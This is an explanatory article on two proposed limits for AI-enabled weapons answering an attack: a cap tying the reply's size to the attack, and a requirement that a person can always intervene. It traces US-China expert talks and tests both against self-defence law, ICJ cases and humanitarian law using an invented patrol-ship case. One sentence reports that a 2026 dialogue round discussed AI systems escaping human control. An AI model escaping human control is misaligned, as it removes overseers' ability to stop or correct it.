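# Limits on Counter-Attacks by AI-Enabled Weapons and the Human Ability to Intervene

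## The two proposals and the weapons they concern

Some weapons can detect an incoming attack and fire back before a person could give the order, and armed forces are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to many others. Two proposed rules would restrain such weapons when they answer an attack. The first is a cap, which would limit a counter-attack based on the attack it answers, so that a small attack would permit only a small reply. The second would require that a person always be able to intervene by stopping or altering what the system is doing in time to change the result.

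People often raise the cap on force and the requirement for human intervention together, but they restrain different things, so a government can accept either one and reject the other. A navy could build an automatic defence that never exceeds a fixed amount of force but that nobody can switch off. This would satisfy the cap but not the requirement for human intervention. It could also put an attentive officer with a working off switch in charge of a system that is allowed to destroy a port in reply to a single shot, which would meet the requirement for human intervention but not the cap.

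### The talks of 2019–2020

The pairing goes back at least to a series of unofficial ("track two") talks between American and Chinese experts. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, organised the talks with two private foundations. The groups met in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online in October 2020. They kept their findings confidential until that December, when the two leaders of the series each published an essay. The leaders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings.

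In his half of *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), Allen lists four subjects of discussion. Three were targets that AI-enabled weapons should never strike, data that nobody should use to train them, and the role the two countries might play in making international norms. Under the remaining subject, "Proportionality and human oversight", the experts asked how countries might avoid unintended military escalation by applying the principle of proportionality to AI-enabled platforms and by involving human oversight.

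Fu's essay contains the clearest statement of the cap. She started from the UN Charter, under which states may use force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence, and concluded that the intensity and scale of force in self-defence must be "commensurate with the seriousness of the attack or threat". Lawyers disagree about whether the law of self-defence requires such a match. Her wording is about states and contains no special rule for machines. The phrase "or threat" also allows a government to measure its response against harm that has not yet happened, which is much harder to assess than the harm from an actual attack.

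The same essay links the cap to human intervention. Fu reported that Chinese experts in particular held that AI-enabled weapons can hardly tell which attacks are "necessary, appropriate and balanced", and that human commanders must therefore keep the initiative. They wanted states to agree on a threshold for human involvement. If the premise is right, the cap is also difficult to apply, because a machine that cannot judge balance could follow a limit only if someone had already defined it in terms that require no such judgement.

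What the two teams affirmed together was more modest. Fu and Allen record three points:

- The use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with customary and international law, "particularly the principles of distinction and proportionality", and both developers and operators should receive training and bear responsibility for compliance.
- Such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, particularly given their technical limitations.
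- The dialogue should continue.

The first point probably does not endorse the cap. It names proportionality alongside distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilians. When lawyers pair the two, they normally use proportionality to mean the rule of war that expected incidental harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. That rule takes no account of how large the enemy's attack was. Fu also wrote that both sides wanted to limit the scope of damage from AI-enabled strikes to prevent collateral damage and avoid escalation. This is closer to the cap, but it does not tie the limit to the enemy's attack either, and Allen's essay does not repeat it. The joint text therefore supports human oversight, while the demand that a reply match the attack rests on Fu's essay.

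Allen added that these understandings reflected the views of the experts involved and not necessarily those of their governments. Still, the dialogue was not far removed from government. The institutes invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, according to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu 2024), an account by two CISS researchers. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman 2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant, said the arrangement lets officials pick up an idea or walk away from it with "total deniability".

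### What the dialogue has published since

The two institutes kept meeting, usually twice a year, and had held fourteen rounds by February 2026. Over that time they developed the idea of human oversight in some detail, but the cap hardly appears in their publications.

An early sign of this is Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024, just before the two governments' first official talks on AI. It repeats the shared understandings on distinction, proportionality and human oversight, and adds that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2019, proportionality was supposed to help states avoid unintended escalation. For that purpose, the paper recommends human oversight and judgment, together with respect for international law in general, and gives proportionality no separate role.

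The experts also considered concrete cases, where one might expect limits on a counter-attack to come up. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) announced a working group that would simulate typical military uses of AI, develop rules for AI weapons from these cases and set up mechanisms for crisis control. Xiao and Zhu write that the scenarios included lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that support battlefield decisions. They single out the lesson that humans are important in managing a crisis.

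In late 2025 members of both delegations returned to the subject of replies. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divided an "AI-powered military crisis" into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A technical failure or a government's decision starts the crisis, an AI-enabled platform acts, the action does harm, and the harmed state responds, perhaps by engaging the attacker or retaliating. If that state responds with AI-enabled platforms, it creates another chance for a machine to fail or to provoke a further round. A cap addresses this risk, but the remedies that Sisson's co-authors proposed concern people and communication. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, suggested that the two countries pledge to require a person's affirmative authorisation before any weapon fires during routine peacetime encounters, such as when aircraft intercept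 each other or one navy shadows another's ships. That goes further than an ability to intervene, because under Kahl's pledge the weapon cannot fire if the operator does nothing. Sun Chenghao of CISS doubted the value of existing arrangements, writing that in many systems nominally under human control, the person's role has shrunk to formal approval or symbolic oversight.

The agenda has since widened. The Dubai round of November 2025 dealt with a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers. According to CISS (2026), the Munich round of February 2026 dealt with AI systems that escape human control and with misuse by non-state actors. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from June 2026, returned to military escalation. In it, Qi Haotian of Peking University warned that a high-speed battlefield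 could move too fast for human commanders and turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain. He proposed a narrow communication channel that would give the two sides time to check whether a dangerous anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading. The state concerned would still decide the size of any reply.

This does not mean the experts rejected the cap. They may have found other subjects more urgent or more open to agreement. But the two proposals do not have equal backing from this dialogue, and it is not safe to assume that Chinese and American experts have jointly endorsed both.

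### What counts as an autonomous weapon, and as control

An AI-enabled weapon uses AI to perform or advise on some function, such as detecting, choosing or striking targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further action by a person. A weapon can be both, or only one of these. A missile whose software recommends a target to a pilot is AI-enabled but not autonomous, and an automatic gun that follows fixed rules about speed and heading may be autonomous without using AI.

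A weapon can be autonomous even if a person can switch it off. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024, since updated) adopts the US Defense Department's definition, which expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can override them but need not approve each strike. Specialists describe such an operator as "on the loop", meaning that the system acts unless the operator stops it. An operator "in the loop" must approve each action before the system takes it.

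The Chinese experts' parallel glossary, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), follows a 2022 Chinese government paper that separates "unacceptable" from "acceptable" autonomous weapons. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, it works without human control throughout its mission, nobody can terminate it once it is active, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that humans cannot predict. An acceptable weapon stays under human control and allows a person to intervene at any time. A weapon apparently must have all five features to be unacceptable, so one with an off switch falls outside that class however much force it may use.

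The two teams also define "meaningful human control" differently. For CISS, it means that a person confirms the critical steps, including target verification and the moment before a strike, which is close to putting a person in the loop. The American definition in Brookings requires informed and conscious decisions about the use of weapons, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and a tested weapon in the hands of trained operators. An officer who understands a defensive system well and decides to switch it on for an hour might meet that standard without approving any individual shot. So when both teams affirmed "appropriate" human oversight in 2020, they may have meant different amounts of it. Neither glossary has an entry for proportionality.

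Even a clear definition does not guarantee real control. In *Restrictions on AI Weapons in Specific Situations*, a paper for an international commission on military AI, Park (2025) lists the possibility of stopping an attack among the factors that affect whether using an AI weapon is lawful. Park considers nominal control a worse problem than an open lack of control. Under nominal control, a person approves the strike but cannot understand or review the system's decision.

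### Interception, counter-strike and retaliation

"Counter-attack" covers any force used in answer to an attack, and both proposals look quite different depending on which kind is at issue.

Interception destroys the incoming missile, drone or shell itself. Warships have done this automatically for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun carried by the US Navy and many others, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile without further human input once the crew has set it to do so. Ships automate interception because a missile flying just above the waves at about the speed of sound arrives about one minute after it comes over the horizon 20 kilometres away. Slower weapons give people more time to take part. Over Ukraine, crews fly small interceptor drones into the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia launches. A pilot usually steers by video, and in some models software keeps the interceptor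 locked on to the target over the last stretch.

A counter-strike is force directed at the attacker's own forces, territory or networks. Artillery is the familiar example. The US Army's AN/TPQ-53 radar tracks shells and rockets in flight and calculates where they came from, so that friendly guns can fire back at the launcher. A person normally gives the order to fire. Automating that order would take little new technology, which is one reason limits have become a practical question.

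Retaliation is a counter-strike meant to punish an attacker or deter further attacks, rather than to stop the one under way. Because it differs from a defensive counter-strike in purpose, an observer may be unable to tell the two apart from the damage alone. No government has acknowledged a conventional system that retaliates without a human order.

A cap has little effect on interception, which only destroys what the attacker sent, although falling debris and stray rounds can still hurt people. The cap matters once force reaches the attacker's side. The requirement for human intervention is hardest to meet during interception, which must happen within seconds or minutes. It is usually easier to meet for a counter-strike, which can often wait.

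### A patrol ship under attack

An invented case brings the differences together. A force on a foreign coast fires four drones at a patrol ship. One hits and wounds three sailors. The ship's defensive system can reply in four ways:

1. shoot down the drones that are still in the air;
2. destroy the launcher that sent them;
3. destroy the coastal battery and its radar, beside which forty villagers live;
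4. strike every battery on that coast.

Reply 1 is an interception. The other three are counter-strikes, and reply 4 looks most like retaliation because it hits batteries that have not fired. The ship's government might argue that those batteries were about to join the attack, in which case the strikes would count as defence.

A cap would presumably permit reply 1 and forbid reply 4. Whether it would permit replies 2 and 3 depends on how one measures the attack. A rule that compares harm done with harm received might not even allow the ship to kill the launcher's crew, since only three sailors were wounded. The rule would allow more if it counted the harm the attack could have caused, because the four drones together could have sunk the ship. The villagers in reply 3 raise a separate problem, because the rule protecting civilians applies whether or not anyone adopts a cap.

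The second proposal sorts the replies by how much time a person has to intervene. An officer on the bridge may have only a few moments to stop the system from firing at the remaining drones, and if she hesitates, another drone may hit. She has longer to decide about the coastal batteries, unless the launcher is about to fire again. But the proposal requires only that she be able to stop reply 4, so she would still comply if she let the system strike every battery on the coast. Only a cap or some other limit on force would prevent that.

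## How large a response self-defence allows

International law already limits how much force a state may use in response to an attack. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, but the Charter sets no limit on the size of the response. The limit comes from customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, and lawyers disagree about whether it works like a cap.

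### Armed attack, necessity and proportionality

A state that claims self-defence must pass three tests in a fixed order: it suffered an armed attack, it needed force to deal with that attack, and the force it used was proportionate. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, stresses that an armed attack only triggers the right. A state that has suffered one still breaks the law if it did not need to use force or used too much.

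The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states, reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, which it identifies by their scale and effects. A state that suffers something less, such as a few shots across a border, can protest or demand compensation but cannot invoke Article 51. The United States disagrees and treats every unlawful use of force as an armed attack. On that view even a small incident can trigger self-defence, and only necessity and proportionality limit the size of the response.

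The victim does not have to wait for damage. Once an enemy has launched a missile, the attack has begun, and a ship may shoot the missile down before it hits. Several scholars also allow a response before any launch if the attack is imminent, while others read Article 51 as excluding it. According to Roscini, a response to an attack that is merely possible has no basis in the Charter or in the general practice of states.

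Under the necessity test, force is lawful only if there is no reasonable alternative, such as negotiation, sanctions, policing or a demand that the attacker stop. The victim need not try these if it can reasonably expect them to fail, and hardly anyone would expect it to negotiate first while an attack is under way. After the attack ends, the case for force weakens with time, unless more attacks are foreseeable. In *Oil Platforms*, a case about American strikes on Iranian installations, the ICJ (2003) called the necessity requirement "strict and objective" and refused to leave governments any "measure of discretion" (paragraph 73). On that approach, a commander's honest belief that she had to fire is not enough by itself.

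The best-known statement of necessity comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*, which had been supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed it. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers now use this formula mainly for attacks that have not yet begun. Firing a naval gun at a missile one minute away meets it almost literally, but it would be too demanding for a state under occupation, which may have months to deliberate and is still allowed to fight to expel the invader.

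Webster also wrote that an act justified by necessity "must be limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it". He measured the size of the response by what the danger required, not by what the enemy had done.

Necessity and proportionality continue to apply after the first shot. A response that was lawful when it began can become unlawful if the attack collapses, if a peaceful solution becomes possible or if the UN Security Council takes effective measures. A weapon that nobody can interrupt might carry on past that point, so Roscini argues that if a state lets AI decide to use force, a person must remain able to stop it. The law on the size of a response thus gives some indirect support to the separate demand for human intervention.

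### Two ways to measure proportionality

Quantitative proportionality requires a response to match the attack in scale and effects, which usually means comparing casualties, damage and weapons. Purpose-based proportionality allows a response as large as is needed to stop the attack, but no larger.

Neither the strict quantitative reading nor the purpose-based reading is always more permissive. Suppose a gun fires one shell across a border every hour and has so far killed one soldier. The only way to stop it is to bomb it, which will kill its crew of eight. The quantitative reading forbids the bombing, while the purpose-based reading allows it. Now suppose instead that the gun kills fifty people in one barrage, and its crew then surrenders to its own government, which disowns them and hands over the gun. The quantitative reading would allow a reply that kills fifty. The purpose-based reading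 would allow no reply because there is no attack left to stop, and a reply would also fail the necessity test.

*Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence* (Kleczkowska, 2023) takes a position in between. It adopts the view of the Belgian lawyer Tom Ruys that a defensive action should be reasonably proportionate to the attack in scale and nature, and that a state has to justify any departure from this by the specific aim of its defence.

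On the purpose-based reading, proportionality is nearly the same as necessity. The scholar David Kretzmer concludes that proportionality in self-defence only means that the force was necessary to achieve a legitimate defensive end. This is a fair criticism of the term "proportionality", but a government still has to decide first whether to use force at all, and then how much, where, with what and for how long.

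### What the International Court of Justice has held

The ICJ has addressed the size of a defensive response in four main cases but has never expressly chosen between the two readings.

*Nicaragua* (1986) concerned American support for rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, the mining of Nicaraguan ports, and attacks on ports, oil installations and a naval base. The United States argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose own rebels received help from Nicaragua. The Court held that supplying rebels with arms is not an armed attack (paragraph 195), which defeated the claim, but it also considered necessity and proportionality (paragraph 237). It found the American measures unnecessary because they began several months after El Salvador had repulsed the rebels' main offensive in January 1981. It also found them disproportionate to the aid Nicaragua had given, whatever its exact amount,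 and objected that they went on long after any supposed attack could have ended. The comparison with the amount of aid looks quantitative, but the objection to the duration fits the purpose-based reading better.

*Nuclear Weapons* (1996) was an advisory opinion, which answers a legal question without deciding a dispute. The Court held that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses (paragraph 39), so they cover AI-enabled weapons. It confirmed that necessity and proportionality are customary law (paragraph 41) and added that a proportionate response must also comply with the law of armed conflict (paragraph 42). Roscini finds support for the purpose-based reading in paragraph 97, where the Court would not rule out even nuclear weapons if a state's survival were at stake.

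The facts of *Oil Platforms* (2003) come closest to those of the patrol ship. On 16 October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. On 14 April 1988 the US warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, which injured ten sailors and badly damaged the ship. Four days after that, American forces attacked two more platform complexes as part of Operation Praying Mantis, in which they also destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft.

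The ICJ rejected the American claim on several grounds:

- **Proof.** The United States had to prove that Iran was responsible (paragraph 57) and could not. Mines found near the *Roberts* had serial numbers matching Iranian ones, which the Court considered "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" (paragraph 71).
- **Armed attack.** Even taken together, and even if Iran was behind them, the incidents of 1987 did not amount to an armed attack on the United States (paragraph 64). If the missile came from more than 100 kilometres away, as the United States alleged, nobody could have aimed it at that particular tanker. The Court did accept that mining a single military vessel might be enough (paragraph 72).
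- **Necessity.** Washington had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but apparently never about military activity on the platforms. American forces had also attacked one platform merely as a "target of opportunity" (paragraph 76).
- **Proportionality.** The first response might have been proportionate if it had been necessary. The second was not. The Court looked at Praying Mantis as a whole and set it against the mining of one ship, which did not sink and lost none of its crew (paragraph 77).

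Uganda sent troops deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo and claimed to be defending itself against rebels based there. In *Armed Activities* (2005), the Court found that Uganda had no right of self-defence on the facts. It added that taking airports and towns "many hundreds of kilometres" from the border seemed neither proportionate to a series of cross-border attacks nor necessary to end them (paragraph 147).

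Paragraph 77 of *Oil Platforms* is the best authority for the quantitative reading, because the Court compared the damage done by each side and did not discuss how much force would have stopped the mining. But the Court also accepted that destroying oil platforms might be a proportionate response to a missile that injured six people, although the two harms were not closely matched. In all three disputes, the claim of self-defence had already failed before the Court reached proportionality, so its remarks on proportionality did not affect the outcome.

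*Oil Platforms* also drew criticism. *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma* described the judgment's confirmation of the Charter's limits on force as "too hesitant". *The Oil Platforms Case*, an academic commentary, concluded that the Court should have dealt with the case differently and that its treatment of self-defence was inadequate.

### Why most scholars reject a matching rule

A strict matching rule could take away a state's only effective defence. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands without killing any British servicemen, and Britain retook them in a war that killed about 900 people. If British forces had been allowed to cause only as many casualties as the invasion had, Argentina could have kept the islands. The Charter calls self-defence an "inherent" right, and Roscini argues that a rule with this result would in effect deny it. The purpose-based reading still restrained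 Britain, because it needed only to recover the islands, not to defeat Argentina. British forces generally did not attack military targets on the mainland.

Much of the support for this reading goes back to Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist who reported on state responsibility to the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law. Ago wrote that a defensive action must aim at repelling the attack "and preventing it from succeeding, and nothing else". In the Commission's debate on his report, recorded in the United Nations' *1620th meeting* (1980), one speaker went further. He took Ago to mean that the question of proportionality did not arise at all against an armed attack, and pointed out that aggressors often suffered more than they had meant to inflict. That is historically true, but Ago's test still sets a limit, which a state reaches when it has defeated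 the attack.

Ago also wrote that a state suffering a series of attacks does not have to answer each with an equally small strike, and may undertake "a single armed action on a much larger scale" to end the series. One then judges the response against all the attacks together. The United States made a similar argument in *Oil Platforms*, citing a pattern of mine and missile attacks, but it could not prove enough of the pattern. A state can therefore rely on a series of attacks only if it can show who was behind them.

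Force used only to punish is unlawful, however small, because it does not stop an attack. Most writers also exclude force used only to deter attackers in general. The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein disagrees and would allow some limited strikes after an attack has ended, if they are meant to deter and not just to punish. This distinction is hard to apply because a government can nearly always describe a punitive strike as a way to prevent the next attack.

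Outsiders cannot observe a government's purpose, but they can compare what it destroyed with what it had to destroy. Roscini treats such comparisons as evidence of whether a response has stayed defensive. The relevant facts include how long the response lasts, how far it reaches, which targets and weapons the state chooses and how much damage it does. If a small guided missile would have disabled a launcher but the state levels the harbour around it, the extra destruction suggests an aim other than defence.

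The quantitative reading does have advantages. It gives governments less room to justify a large response by inflating a threat, because the damage an attack has done is easier to check than the danger it might still pose. Roscini accepts that this reading would also be easier for a machine to apply. These are good reasons to compare the scale of the response with the scale of the attack, but weaker reasons to make that comparison decisive, given what a strict match would have meant in the Falklands.

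### Fu Ying's "commensurate" response

Fu's requirement that force be "commensurate with the seriousness of the attack or threat" sounds quantitative because it ties the size of the response to the attack. Her reference to intensity and scale also resembles the language lawyers use to compare the two sides' force. If "seriousness" means the harm done so far, she is describing a rule that the response must match that harm, and most scholars would say the law contains no such rule.

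But a serious attack can also mean one that is hard to stop. A commensurate response is then one that meets the danger, which is close to the purpose-based reading. The words "or threat" support this interpretation because they cover harm still to come, but they create a legal difficulty because a threat in the ordinary sense is not enough to justify self-defence. Article 51 refers to an armed attack that occurs, and even those who accept earlier action require an imminent attack.

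The wording best fits Ruys's intermediate position, since "commensurate" suggests rough equivalence, not an exact match. On that reading, it is a defensible but incomplete summary of current law, because it leaves out the reason for which a state is allowed to exceed equivalence. Governments could still agree on a strict cap for AI-enabled weapons, but it would be a new and tighter rule, not one that the Charter already imposes.

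### The patrol ship's four replies

Whether the ship's state may invoke self-defence depends first on whether it has suffered an armed attack. One drone wounded three sailors, which is less harm than the mine did to the *Samuel B. Roberts*. The state has a stronger case because the ICJ has said that an attack on a single military vessel might suffice, and because the four drones together could have sunk the ship. It also matters whether someone aimed the drones at this ship. The question would be easy to answer under the American view that any unlawful use of force permits self-defence.

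The government must also know who attacked it. Radar can trace a drone back to a stretch of coast, but it cannot establish whether the army, a militia or a mutinous crew launched it. In *Oil Platforms*, matching serial numbers and years of litigation were not enough to prove responsibility, and a defensive system would have only seconds to identify the attacker.

If the coastal state did carry out an armed attack, the two readings give these results:

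| Reply | Quantitative proportionality | Purpose-based proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shoot down the remaining drones | Lawful | Lawful |
| 2. Destroy the launcher | Doubtful if only the three wounded count; probably lawful if the danger to the whole ship counts | Lawful if the launcher is likely to fire again and nothing milder would stop it |
| 3. Destroy the battery and its radar | Probably excessive | Lawful only if destroying the launcher alone would leave the battery able to continue the attack |
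| 4. Strike every battery on the coast | Excessive | Lawful only with good evidence that the other batteries were about to join in |

Whether Reply 2 counts as defence depends on facts that change quickly. Destroying the launcher is defence if it has a second load of drones, but probably serves no defensive purpose if it has no drones left and its crew has fled, even though the damage is the same. The ship might also be able to sail out of range, although the law does not require a state to abandon every stretch of sea that someone fires on.

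For reply 3, the forty villagers count in the purpose-based assessment as well as under the separate wartime rule, because harm to civilians is one of the effects of the response.

Reply 4 resembles Operation Praying Mantis, whose proportionality the Court judged as a whole. If a ship carried out replies 1 to 4 as dozens of small strikes, their proportionality would likewise depend on their total, so a limit on single shots alone would not be enough to keep the response proportionate.

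Ago's argument could change the result if drones had been fired from the same coast at passing ships on each of the last ten nights. The ship's government could then compare its response with all ten attacks, and it would have a stronger case for replies 2 and 3. It would still need a reason to strike batteries that had taken no part.

### When a ship defends itself

Under a doctrine called unit self-defence, the commander of a ship, an aircraft or a group of soldiers may respond immediately to an attack on that unit, such as an incoming drone, without waiting for their government to decide whether it counts as an armed attack. American rules of engagement treat this as both a right and a duty, and extend it to cases where an opponent clearly intends to attack. Most automatic defences are used for unit self-defence.

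Lawyers agree that military units defend themselves in practice, but they dispute where the right to do so comes from. One view is that it comes from Article 51 of the UN Charter, because the unit belongs to the state and its commander exercises the state's right on the spot. This works well under the American definition of an armed attack. Under the ICJ's definition it leaves a gap, because a drone that threatens three sailors may fall short of an armed attack, yet nobody thinks the sailors must let it hit them.

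Others therefore regard unit self-defence as a separate customary right, which even a minor attack can trigger but which permits only an immediate and limited reply. A third explanation starts from each person's right under national criminal law to protect their own life. That right can explain why a court would acquit the sailor who fires, but not why one state may use force against another.

Reply 1 is lawful under any of these theories. Reply 2 may also be lawful if the launcher is about to fire again. Replies 3 and 4 go beyond protecting the ship, and the state would have to justify them under Article 51.

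Kleczkowska does not treat the unit's right of self-defence separately. She groups ship-mounted interceptors such as SeaRAM, an American system that fires short-range missiles, with land-based defences such as Israel's Iron Dome. She considers their legality "indisputable" because they react to an armed attack on the state and do not strike first. Her conclusion is convincing for interception, but her reason does not cover every case. If the ICJ is right that lesser attacks fall outside Article 51, the legal basis for shooting down a single stray drone may have to be the unit's own right.

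She is more cautious about the wider use of autonomous weapons in self-defence. In her view, the law does not rule them out in advance, and the lawfulness of their use depends mostly on how people programmed them and when they switched them on. The weapons can reliably satisfy necessity and proportionality only in situations that their designers foresaw, and states should not use them to strike first. For the patrol ship, this means the main legal decision comes earlier, when the officer activates the system. The officer has to know then which of the four replies it can make, because she may be unable to change that once the drones appear.

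The dispute over the legal basis would matter more if the patrol boat had no crew. If unit self-defence rests on the protection of life, it offers little justification for defending an empty boat. If the boat acts for the state, the absence of a crew makes no difference in principle, though an attack that destroys only a machine is harder to describe as one of the gravest uses of force.

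## Limits inside a war: civilian harm and reprisals

The law of self-defence governs whether a state may fight and how far it may go. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how wars are fought and binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. On the prevailing view, IHL applies as soon as two states exchange fire, so the officer on the patrol ship has to follow both bodies of law from the first drone onwards.

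Under IHL, a strike on military targets does not have to match the size of the enemy's last strike. An army that has lost one tank may destroy fifty, and it may attack soldiers who have not yet fired at anyone. It also does not matter who fired first. Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers acts of violence "in attack or in defence", as *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* explains. A counter-strike therefore has to meet the same rules as any other attack.

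Some of those rules protect the enemy's soldiers. Nobody may attack a soldier who has surrendered or is defenceless because of wounds, or fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, warns that using large numbers of autonomous weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury might break the last of these rules. The warning appears in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. But the limit most likely to restrict a counter-strike protects civilians.

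### The civilian-harm rule

Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol bans an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries or property damage that would be excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule also binds states outside the Protocol, such as the United States, because it is customary law in both wars between states and civil wars, according to *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012).

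Before firing, the attacker has to compare the civilian harm it can reasonably foresee with the military advantage it expects. In the ICRC's view, civilian harm includes indirect effects, however distant or delayed, if they are foreseeable and the attack causes them. If a strike cuts the power to a hospital, foreseeable patient deaths a week later count as civilian harm. The military advantage has to be substantial and relatively close, which rules out speculative benefits.

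In reply 3, the ship destroys the coastal battery and its radar. The battery is a lawful target and its crew are not civilians, but the forty villagers beside it are. Suppose the officer expects the strike to kill ten of them. If the battery is about to fire on a convoy carrying hundreds of troops, the advantage of destroying it is large. Lawyers might well disagree about whether ten deaths are excessive, because there is no agreed standard for how many civilian deaths a given military advantage justifies. If the battery has run out of missiles and cannot get more for weeks, the advantage is small and hardly anyone would defend the strike.

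The three wounded sailors don't count on either side of this comparison. If the drones had missed the ship or killed its entire crew, the number of villagers at risk would be the same, and so would the advantage of destroying the battery, provided it posed the same danger to other ships. The earlier attack matters only as evidence that the people on the coast are willing to fire and able to hit. An officer who accepts more civilian deaths because the enemy has hurt her shipmates is misapplying the rule.

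A cap therefore cannot replace the civilian-harm rule. A small missile well within the cap might still kill ten villagers for almost no military gain, and a huge strike on an uninhabited coast might exceed the cap without harming any civilians.

Even when the expected harm is not excessive, the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce it. The ship might use a smaller warhead, warn the villagers or wait until they have left. If destroying the radar alone would bring a similar advantage with less danger to them, it must attack only the radar. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse skipping these precautions. If the weapon acts too fast for anyone to give a warning, and a slower weapon would achieve the same aim, the law may require the slower one.

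Autonomy also means that someone has to make the assessment earlier. A gunner who fires at the battery knows roughly what is there at that moment, but an officer who activates an autonomous system at dawn does not know which target it will strike or when. The ICRC concludes that she must be satisfied that every strike the system might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. If the village holds a market at noon, her assessment has to allow for the crowd. This becomes harder as the area and the period grow.

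States also disagree about how much of an operation they may count as one attack. Britain, France, Germany and several others maintain that civilian harm should be weighed against the military advantage of the attack "as a whole", which can justify more harm in a single strike than that strike's own results would. The ICRC accepts this for concerted strikes but insists that the attack must have defined limits. Its example is a set of autonomous weapons that target radars as part of one assault on an air-defence system. By the same logic, the ship's commander could count strikes on the battery's radar and launchers together, but could not include strikes on every other battery on the coast just because the same system carried them out.

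### Whether self-defence still limits the campaign

Lawyers dispute how long the proportionality test of self-defence goes on applying after a war has begun.

Christopher Greenwood, a British lawyer who later became a judge of the ICJ, argued that a state must limit its force to what defence requires until the fighting ends. On this view, a campaign that exceeds that limit is unlawful even if every strike in it complies with IHL. Yoram Dinstein disagrees when the original attack is grave enough to justify war. He would then let the victim fight until it has defeated the aggressor, without measuring its response against that attack. He thinks a minor incident cannot justify a war, and he wants brief exchanges of fire to be roughly equal, though he would also allow some deterrent strikes after an attack.

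Dinstein can cite the Second World War, in which the Allies demanded Germany's unconditional surrender. Few people think they should have stopped at the German border. The UN Charter had not yet taken effect, but the reason for going on would be the same today, because an aggressor who is merely driven back may rearm and return. Greenwood's view can also allow this, since purpose-based proportionality lets a state defeat its enemy if it will not be safe otherwise. The two views give different answers when the attack is over and no serious danger remains. Dinstein would still let the victim press on to total victory, which is difficult to reconcile with a Charter that permits force only as an exception. The ICJ has also assessed military operations as a whole, although none of its cases involved the kind of war Dinstein has in mind.

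The dispute makes little difference to the patrol ship's first exchange, because both men would apply a self-defence limit to it. It matters more once a war has gone on for weeks. An automated artillery system might respond to every enemy shell by striking the gun that fired it. Each strike may be lawful under IHL, but if the enemy keeps pulling its guns back, the strikes will land deeper in its territory. On Greenwood's view, they could eventually exceed what defence requires. Neither the system nor its crew is in a good position to detect this, so the government would have to limit the area and the targets in advance.

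### Reprisals and their conditions

One part of IHL, the law of reprisals, does measure a response against what the enemy did. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act in war, done to make an enemy stop its own violations. A strike that IHL already permits is not legally a reprisal and needs no special justification, although newspapers use the word for almost any retaliation.

Reprisals in war also differ from armed reprisals in peacetime, as Darcy (2003) explains in *The Evolution of the Law of Belligerent Reprisals*. In peacetime, the question is whether a state may use force at all. If an attack has ended and no more are foreseeable, a delayed armed response is generally what Roscini calls a prohibited reprisal, not self-defence. So a government cannot cite the wartime rules to justify firing on a neighbour after a border incident.

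Rule 145 of the ICRC's customary-law study allows wartime reprisals only under what Rymarczyk (2025) calls "stringent conditions". The five conditions are purpose, last resort, proportion, a decision at the highest level of government, and termination.

A reprisal may be used only to make the enemy comply with IHL, not for revenge or punishment. The enemy must already have violated IHL. Starting the war, even illegally, does not count, because the ban on starting wars comes from the UN Charter, not IHL. This rules out a reprisal for the attack on the patrol ship. A warship is a lawful target in war, so even if the coastal state had no right to launch the drones, it did not violate IHL by aiming them at the ship. If it had knowingly fired on a marked hospital ship, it would have violated IHL, and this condition for a reprisal would be met.

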